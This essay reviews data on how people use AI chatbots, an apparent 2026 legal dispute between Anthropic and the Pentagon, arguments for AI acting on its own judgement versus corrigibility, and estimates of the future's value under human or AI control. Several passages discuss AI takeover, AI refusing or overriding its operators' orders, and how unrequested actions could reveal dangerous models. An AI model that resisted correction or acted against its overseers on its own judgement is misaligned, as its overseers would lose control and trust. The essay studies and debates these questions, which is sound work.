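Aaron Chatterji and other economists studied about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, mainly because existing users changed what they asked for. In the Fuqua School of Business's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, Chatterji called the 27% of messages that were about work surprisingly high for a consumer product, since people would hardly spend that much of their TikTok or Netflix time on work.

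United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that practical guidance was the most common topic, with 29% of messages. Tutoring, which is part of this category, made up about 10%. Searching for information rose from 14% to 24%, while help with writing fell from 36% to 24%. About 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

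That share is small, but if ChatGPT gets 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million. Counting messages also gives a question about a recipe the same weight as one about whether to have children. But the category mixes reflection with ordinary relationship trouble, and the study has no separate category for ethics, so it doesn't show how many people ask AI what they ought to want.

Claude's users seem much the same. Anthropic found in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were mainly about emotional or personal needs, such as advice, coaching or companionship. These categories overlap, since someone with a problem at work may want advice about a colleague, career help and support for burnout in the same conversation.

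More recent data also show a shift towards personal use. Anthropic (2026) classed 42% of conversations in its chat app from 5 to 12 February 2026 as personal, up from 35% in its November 2025 data. People who had used Claude for longer got better results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* points out that this could widen inequality. An AI that served everyone equally faithfully might still do more for people who knew what to ask.

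These studies give little support to the first half of the two-step story, in which people use AI to find out what they should use it for. They aren't strong evidence against it either, because most people have no decision to make about the far future and so have little reason to ask. It would be more informative to know whether presidents and chief executives ask AI to question their aims, but the studies don't report their use separately. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey asking users what they would want from AI in an ideal world (Anthropic, 2026).

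### Handing over judgement

Some people ask AI what to believe or do, and a few seem to stop judging for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude to find those that could distort people's picture of reality, give them value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

Anthropic illustrates this with someone going through a rough patch in a relationship who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. The table shows how each kind of harm could arise and how often the researchers found severe potential for it.

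| What the AI could distort | In the relationship example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms without question that the partner is manipulative | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Values | It tells the user to put self-protection before communication | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | It writes a confrontational message, which the user sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential to distort someone's values.

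These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what happened after a conversation ended. But some people had clearly sent messages Claude wrote for them, and some of them came back to say they regretted it and should have trusted their intuition.

These people asked Claude what to do, or whether they were in the right, and accepted the answer with little resistance. Claude wasn't usually pushing them towards anything. They also tended to rate these conversations higher than others, much as participants in the flattery experiments preferred the adviser that agreed with them. So an AI that simply tries to give users what they want could make this problem worse, unless it can tell that they also want to keep thinking for themselves.

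### Who gains when companies use AI

Companies hand over whole tasks to AI more often than individuals do. In September 2025, Anthropic found that companies connecting their own software to Claude delegated the task, rather than working on it with Claude, in 77% of the sampled use. In the chat app, the share was about half.

If AI replaces paid work, more of a country's income should go to owners and less to workers. In the United States, the share of national income that goes to employees' pay and benefits has fallen over the past half-century. On its face, this fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that workers will lose their economic importance.

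But the decline began long before modern AI, and most of it came before 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists have blamed competition from low-wage countries, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies. These causes didn't stop in 2022, and some could also account for any fall since.

AI can also lower workers' share of income without replacing anyone. When companies spend heavily on data centres, chip makers' profits rise, so a smaller share of income goes to workers even if nobody has lost a job. Researchers can't separate this effect from the effect of replacing workers by looking at the national total. They would need to compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that didn't.

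Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If the economy grows by 4% while the workers' share falls from 50% to 49%, their total pay rises by 1.9%, while all other income, including profit, rises by 6.1%. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly 90% of household-owned stock, so most people would get little of the extra profit unless the government taxed it.

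People also gain as consumers. The Fuqua School of Business cites research in which Americans wanted almost $100 for each month they went without AI tools. National income leaves out most of this benefit, because many people use AI for free or pay much less than it is worth to them. AI may therefore be making ordinary people better off for now, even as their share of income falls. But the benefit gives them no bargaining power, and companies could take some of it back by raising prices.

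### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments rarely reveal what they ask of AI, but Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon has made some of it public. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to facts both sides accepted in the California court. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or enforce the limits technically.

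In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to deal with.

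On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

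The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Six days later, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one for each law the Pentagon had relied on.

Officials didn't always act as if they feared sabotage. On 2 March, a senior Pentagon official wrote a memo describing Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. Two days later, the same official emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

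### What the courts decided

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and that the designation didn't meet the law's terms, which concern adversaries who might sabotage a system. Anthropic can't change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has it.

The federal appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it weighed Anthropic's financial losses against the needs of an army at war and declined to suspend the other designation during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

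On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. It applied a broader law from 2018, which the majority read as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs, even with good intentions. Anthropic has no remote off switch for Claude, but the majority reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority concluded that the Pentagon therefore "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

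Because the laws differ, the appeals court could say it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower one. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge saw retaliation for criticism, while the appeals majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that states its conditions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

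On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians are among those backing the request, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

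The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful operator may put a lot of pressure on a company that won't provide unrestricted AI, and can turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many others who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. The Pentagon's demand doesn't prove that it planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, since it may have objected mainly to a supplier setting limits.

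The government has a reasonable democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and it would be strange for a company to decide which lawful orders an army may carry out. But requiring orders to be lawful protects people only as well as the law does. The security chief who hunts a banned newspaper's contacts may be obeying his country's law. Even in a democracy, agencies can legally buy a lot of data about people's movements and habits, and AI could combine it into a detailed record of nearly everyone's life before any legislature considered whether to allow it.

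### Whom the AI is supposed to serve

The restrictions in this dispute were in a contract, but developers also train models to follow written principles. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Under both, the developer's own rules come first, and the model then generally gives more weight to the businesses that build products with it than to the people who use those products. So neither company is trying to build an AI purely intent-aligned with its user.

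The documents differ more in their reasons for obedience. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful because it has good values and cares about people. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if Anthropic asks. But it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist retraining or shutdown. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate power.

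OpenAI puts more weight on a chain of command. The Model Spec sets some limits, including on helping with serious harm, but it tells models not to adopt further goals for their own sake. A model shouldn't take it upon itself to enforce law or morality, for example by reporting a user to the authorities.

Both companies would presumably want their models to refuse the security chief. Claude is meant to see for itself that the arrests are wrong, while an OpenAI model would rely more on a rule against helping with persecution. The models could act differently in cases nobody had thought to write a rule about, such as how to treat a new kind of digital mind. Claude would have more freedom there to act on its own judgment, whether that judgment was right or wrong.

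An AI company's written principles don't always cover the models where they matter most. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A rule against helping with coups, for example, is of limited use if it doesn't apply to the models that armies run.

### A good citizen or just a good assistant

MacAskill and Davidson, in *The importance of AI character*, expect AI's honesty, obedience and altruism to have a big effect on how well the future goes. They argue that developers can influence these traits despite pressure from customers and competitors, because that pressure leaves room for choice, some changes require little sacrifice and do a lot of good, and early choices may persist. Their argument seems more convincing for consumer products than for military ones, where a single customer was able to shut Anthropic out.

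*AI character is a big deal*, another version of the argument, describes two scenarios for a pair of rival countries. In the first, each assumes that the other's AI is a tool of domination, and the country that feels threatened talks of attacking data centres. In the second, both run their AI under a constitution they negotiated and can verify. The weaker government then knows that the stronger one's AI won't help depose it, an assurance the stronger government couldn't give if its AI obeyed every order.

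Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI should go beyond refusals and do some things that benefit people other than the user, even if this makes it slightly less helpful to the user. It compares such an AI to a lorry driver who stops to help after a crash, even though this delays the delivery. For instance, an AI arranging a factory's waste disposal might point out that the cheapest contractor has polluted a river and suggest another that charges a little more. The owner might well agree, having never thought about the pollution.

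Suggestions of this kind could matter a great deal because people seldom bring up ethics themselves. If AI carried out a billion tasks a day and such suggestions improved the result of one in 10,000, they would improve 100,000 results a day. Animals, digital minds and future people might benefit most, since they can't take part in the conversation.

The main alternative is to make AI "corrigible", meaning here that it accepts correction and has no agenda of its own. One argument for this is that a few companies would otherwise choose values for billions of people. Unlike a human employee with odd moral views, who affects one workplace, a model with the same views would act on them in every workplace that used it.

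Another argument is that an AI with its own aims has more reason to seek power. A reply in the comments on *AI character is a big deal* accepts that some training targets may be less likely than others to lead to AI takeover, and gives corrigibility as the classic example.

Training models to help other people unprompted could also make dangerous models harder to spot. Suppose one model in 1,000 has dangerous goals, and dangerous models do something nobody asked for in 2% of tests. If safe models do so in only 0.01% of tests, a model that takes a single unrequested action has about a 17% chance of being dangerous, and its developer should investigate. If safe models have been trained to help unprompted and do so in 1% of tests, that chance is only about 0.2%. The developer would then have to judge whether each action was really kind, which is much harder than noticing that nobody had asked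 for it.

Because Forethought takes the danger of AI takeover seriously, it favours giving AI virtues and rules of thumb that depend on the situation, rather than a fixed goal that the AI pursues everywhere. Power is of little use to an AI that is being considerate while booking waste disposal, but it might be very useful to one whose goal is to reduce pollution worldwide.

Such mild drives would mostly help operators who had overlooked somebody's interests and didn't mind a reminder. They would do little to stop the security chief, who knows whom he is harming. To stop him, an AI would have to keep refusing when he insisted, and he could then look for another supplier, as Hegseth did.

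## Scenarios and estimates: how good people expect a human-controlled future to be

A few people have tried to estimate how good the future would be with a single number that accounts for everything an operator might want and everything that might get in the way. Their estimates range from under 1% to over 95% of what is possible, and some think the future could be worse than nothing. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they assumed.

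### From 1% to 95%

MacAskill has revised his estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, from below 1% of what it could be to near 10%, and then to 5–10%. These are averages, so 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future and almost nothing otherwise, or the certainty of a future a tenth as good as the best. He expects so much loss mainly because he thinks that only a narrow range of futures is near-best and that few people will try to bring one about.

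Estimates of how good the future will be if humanity survives affect which work is most valuable. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives would be 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8%. Eliminating extinction risk would raise it to 10%, while improving surviving futures from 10% to 15% would raise it to 12%. If surviving futures were already 90% as good as the best possible one, the expected value would be 72%. Eliminating extinction risk would then add 18 points, while improving those futures could add at most 8.

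Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, is at the other extreme. In 2022 he estimated that if people align superintelligence with humanity's ideal preferences, there is a roughly 100% chance of a "strong utopia", in which the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value. If they build a superintelligence without doing this, he expects it to destroy humanity. In that case, he gave a 90% chance that the universe would mostly lack conscious experience and a 10% chance that it would be good on balance.

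Soares and MacAskill disagree less than it seems from their numbers. An intent-aligned AI pursues ideal preferences only if its operator asks it to. MacAskill expects most of the loss to happen because operators won't ask or won't agree on what the ideal is, while Soares's estimate assumes this problem has been solved.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and the fairly optimistic commenter in Neyman's thread, guessed that if humans stay in control, more than half of intergalactic computing resources will go to whatever people choose after careful, altruistic reflection. He also estimated that, by his own values after reflection, humanity would achieve about two-thirds as much value as he would if he controlled the universe, and an AI that had seized power would achieve about a ninth as much. Both figures leave out gains from trade, and he was "incredibly unconfident" about them.

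On these figures, human control is six times as good as AI control. But Greenblatt judges these futures by his own idealised values, so the two-thirds figure depends on most people ending up with values close to his. Someone who expects people's values to diverge, as Ana's and Ben's do over serenity and hilarity, would give the same future a much lower number.

### Whether it would be better than nothing

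Some people have asked only whether the future would be good or bad on balance. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that its expected value is positive, so preventing extinction is worthwhile. They expected future people to do more good than harm, because those people would have better tools than ours and at least some concern for others. They also argued that later generations could decide against settling space if it looked like a mistake.

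Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, doubts that the value of human expansion is highly positive. A lot of progress has come from people improving their own lives, and that works only when those who suffer also have power. Farmed animals have no power, and digital minds may have none either, so their lives would depend entirely on how much others cared.

Brian Tomasik, who has long written about astronomical suffering, is more pessimistic. He thinks space settlement would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. But because others care a great deal about spreading through space, he favors a moral trade over trying to stop them. He would let them settle space in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

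These disagreements are partly about facts and partly about how to weigh suffering. Greenblatt guessed that the worst use of a computer is perhaps five times as bad as the best use is good. Someone who put the ratio at 100 could agree with him about everything that will happen and still think the future would be worse than an empty universe.

### Whether aligned AI would be better than unaligned AI

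People who argue for intent alignment usually assume that the alternative is close to worthless. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has questioned this assumption from a total utilitarian standpoint.

He expects people to use aligned AI mainly to increase their own consumption. They want happiness, comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and few strongly want to fill the universe with happy strangers. If so, whether the AI workers are conscious will depend on whether conscious minds happen to be efficient workers. The same would be largely true if unaligned AIs ran their own economy, so there is little reason to expect more happy minds in one world than in the other.

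Barnett also thinks that people underestimate unaligned AI. Consciousness probably evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive worm more than 500 million years ago, so it may not be rare in complex minds. AI that learns from human writing will probably pick up human moral concepts, even if it doesn't share people's exact preferences. Humans also set a low standard for AI to match by utilitarian measures, since most of the other conscious beings they create are animals raised for food, and many people would rather preserve a wilderness than build a data centre full of happy minds on it.

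In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano noted that many people would be content for AI to inherit the universe because they think of it as humanity's child. He thought it just as accurate to compare AI to a company, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximise its profits. Barnett replied that even an AI with such a goal might enjoy achieving it, and that a person's wish for a luxury watch isn't obviously nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip.

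Barnett still thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive today, because they want to stay alive and AI that shares their preferences would protect them. But he claims that its benefit for the very long run is unclear and could be about zero.

Greenblatt replied that the comparison depends on whether humans or AIs would deliberately create more good lives, not on their ordinary consumption. A computer running a mind designed to have a superb life could produce far more value than the same computer running a mind designed to make furniture. If it produced 1,000 times as much, and people devoted only 1% of their resources to such lives, that 1% would supply 91% of all the value. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own views than AIs whose training had left them with strange and complicated goals.

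Barnett didn't see why deliberate goodness had to be altruistic, since an AI that gives itself intense happiness for selfish reasons adds as much value as one that gives the same happiness to someone else. Greenblatt answered that there are only about ten billion humans, so their selfish enjoyment can't add much value unless they create more beings. But people with linear selfish preferences would fill galaxies with copies of themselves. If the copies are happy, a selfish human or AI future could be worth a lot to a total utilitarian.

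Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, offered a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's. An AI aligned with humanity would give Shah's values a weight of one in 1,000. An unaligned AI would draw its values at random from the million, so it would give Shah's an average weight of one in a million, however many sets it drew. For example, if it drew 1,000 sets, it would have a one-in-1,000 chance of including Shah's, and would then give them a weight of one in 1,000.

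The random draw is the weak point, because Barnett argued that the values of AI trained on human writing wouldn't be random. He also asked whether Shah should worry just as much about the next generation of humans. Human values can change a great deal too, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah said he did worry about that, but less, because he has more in common with future humans than with unaligned AI.

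Another reply was that alignment keeps options open. If people stay in charge and later learn that some kind of AI would make a better successor, they can hand over the universe, whereas an AI that had taken control might never hand it back. Barnett answered that the option is valuable only if the people in charge would use it well, and the same doubt applies to the two-step story.

Barnett's account of what people would ask for fits the surveys and usage records, in which most requests are modest and personal. But modest wishes may use very little of a galaxy's resources, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen to the rest. If Greenblatt is right that people with modest wishes won't want the rest, a small group with ambitious wishes will decide what happens to it, and what that group is like matters more than what most people want.

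Greenblatt thought unaligned AI would probably be somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, since aliens might otherwise use the resources. He thought it would still be better than leaving those resources unused forever, and attributed perhaps half of its value to deals with distant civilisations in which each side can only reason about the other. Wei Dai's best guess was that an unaligned AI's universe would have negative value, which would make even a mediocre human future an improvement. He guessed this partly because he gives some weight to views that focus on suffering.

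### How *AI 2040* ends

The most detailed picture of what life would be like in a good outcome is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends a course of action, called Plan A, and describes what would follow if the United States took it. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the earlier scenario *AI 2027*.

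*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarises the plot of the scenario, which the post's author, Scott Alexander, helped write. The United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The economy grows so fast that every person receives a yearly dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

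Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AI is aligned, governments give it control of what the scenario calls the sovereignty layer. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but if one of them tries to launch nuclear weapons in a coup, the AI refuses, which is a large exception to intent alignment. Superintelligence comes after that, solves whatever philosophical problems can be solved, and helps governments plan the settlement of space.

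An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how the galaxies would be divided. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project kept this material out of the main text because policymakers in Washington might find a discussion of galaxy auctions too strange. Everyone gets a claim to an equal part of the reachable universe, about one ten-billionth, or two galaxies. People can sell their claims, perhaps after a waiting period, and the rich can buy them with assets on Earth. One proposal would set aside 10% of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically. Universal rules would forbid slavery and torture.

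No one knows how much of the universe would be sold. One rough estimate is that $20 million, invested well today, would eventually buy a millionth of it, or 20,000 galaxies at $1,000 each. A person's two galaxies would then be worth $2,000 in today's money. At that price, the whole reachable universe would cost $20 trillion, about what Forbes's billionaires owned in 2026. But UmamiCuboid, a LessWrong commenter, doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners, since most people care at least a little about what happens in their part of the universe.

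People who keep their galaxies may do bad or pointless things with them. Wei Dai asked what would stop religious believers from telling their intent-aligned AI to keep them faithful forever, and expected the practice to spread. A commenter on *AI 2040* was less worried, expecting dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years at most. The commenter added that mutual tolerance has worked better than wars of religion. History supports the point about tolerance, but people in the past couldn't use AI to keep their beliefs fixed.

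Another reader asked why anyone would negotiate the treaty first. If superintelligence can work out exactly what counts as torture, it could presumably solve the rest of moral philosophy a little later, and people could then use that knowledge to divide the universe. A co-author of the scenario agreed that AI might be able to solve nearly all these problems and that letting it do so was "basically the right move". The detailed rules were meant to illustrate a possible solution. The scenario therefore still relies on people using AI to find out what to do, and the co-author admitted that making AI good enough at philosophy could be very difficult.

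Someone would also have to enforce the bans on slavery and torture in billions of places. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming horrific, about 20 would. The supplement suggests sending an AI guard with every probe to protect property rights. Forethought would also have the guards prevent vast suffering, and thinks that each guard would then probably have to inspect how its colony used its computers. A guard would also have to be stronger than everyone in its colony, so a bug in identical guards could endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless people could be sure that the guards would enforce only a short list of rules.

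### A permanent underclass with two galaxies each

The ending drew criticism within weeks. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that if people can sell their claims, the distribution of wealth in one decade would become a permanent feature of the universe. The critic would be grateful for the rest of the scenario, which they place between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well they expect things to go, meaning they see at least a 95% chance that reality will be worse.

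The critic's main argument is that unequal ownership of galaxies would lead to unequal lifespans. Owning a thousand mansions is not much better than owning ten, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. People who live as computer programs could turn that energy into extra years, so someone with a thousand galaxies would live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The poorer person would still live for an extraordinarily long time, so whether the gap matters depends on whether a trillion years of life is a thousand times better than a billion.

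After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The critic also worries that if everyone expects to keep forever whatever they own when superintelligence arrives, they will have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains.

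One remedy would be to ban people from selling their claims, as most countries ban the sale of organs. But this would also prevent some of the best trades, such as the one that leaves the Milky Way to the majority and the distant galaxies to total utilitarians. If altruists are 1% of the population, a ban would keep their share of the galaxies near 1%. If people could sell, Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists might compete for about a tenth of the distant galaxies.

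The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, such as mining it and sending the output home. But seven eighths of the reachable galaxies could never send anything back, because on Ord's scale a round trip can reach only half as far as a one-way journey and so covers an eighth of the volume.

The other remedy is to leave most of the universe unallocated for now. People could divide up everything within 1,000 light years and let later generations decide about the next 1,000, and so on. The first round would include millions of stars but no galaxy besides our own, so almost every decision would stay open. A commenter pointed out that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves. The critic suggested counting all of a person's clones as one person, though that would be hard to apply once the clones had changed. A similar idea in the supplement is to distribute 10%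 of the resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a thousand years.

Another commenter thought the problem was more fundamental, because the rich use their wealth to get laws that make them richer. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that human property rights will survive superintelligence, which both sides of this dispute assume. If the AI is intent-aligned, property rights could survive, but only as long as those who control the AI want them to.

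### A small calculation

These disagreements are easier to compare if they all go into one sum. Suppose the value of the future, as a share of the best possible, is

value = (chance of broad control × share of resources guided by reflection × share of value achieved) − loss from deliberate harm

"Broad control" means that many people share power over the AI. "Share of value achieved" means how good the reflective choices are. The calculation assigns zero value to everything else, including any future with a single ruler and any galaxy whose owner never reflected. This is too pessimistic, but it keeps the calculation simple.

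In a middle case, there is a 60% chance of broad control, reflection guides 30% of resources, and those resources achieve 30% of their possible value. Multiplying these gives 5.4%. For harm, suppose one person in ten wants to punish others without end, roughly as in the survey, and spends 1% of their resources on it, or 0.1% of all resources. If harm counts five times as much as the best use of the same resources, as Greenblatt guessed, the loss is 0.5%, which leaves 4.9%.

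The middle values are only illustrations, so their closeness to MacAskill's latest estimate doesn't support it. Changing one input at a time is more useful. For reflection, the low figure is one tenth, the share of distant galaxies that altruists might compete for, and the high figure is Greenblatt's one half. The figures for value achieved come from the two versions of the Ana and Ben example, where each thinks the other's universe is worth 1% as much as their own in one version and 90% in the other.

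| Input changed | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of broad control | 30% | 2.2% | 90% | 7.6% |
| Share guided by reflection | 10% | 1.3% | 50% | 8.5% |
| Share of value achieved | 1% | −0.3% | 90% | 15.7% |
| Resources spent on harm | 1% | 0.4% | None | 5.4% |
| Weight of harm | 100 | −4.6% | 1 | 5.3% |

The share of value achieved matters most when only one input changes. The estimate shifts by 16 points depending on whether reflective people end up wanting nearly the same things, about twice as much as it shifts with how many people reflect. Soares gets above 95% by assuming that all three positive inputs are close to 100%. Greenblatt's estimate of two-thirds would require the inputs for reflection and value achieved to average above 80%, even if broad control were certain.

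Of the three positive inputs, the chance of broad control matters least. How much it matters depends on the value of a future under a single ruler, which is set at zero in the sum. If a single ruler would do as well as everyone else, the chance of broad control wouldn't matter, and the result would be 8.5%. If a single ruler's future were worth −10% on average, raising the chance of broad control from 30% to 90% would move the result from −4.8% to 6.6%. So people who disagree about concentrated power need to say how bad they expect a single ruler to be, as well as how likely they think a single ruler is.

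Unlike the other inputs, harm is subtracted. If people spend 1% of resources on it and it has a weight of 100, the loss is 100%, and the middle case falls to about −95%. Even with the optimistic value for every other input, the result is about −60%. No amount of reflection by the other owners can make up for that, but stopping the harm would require only the resources they spend on enforcement.
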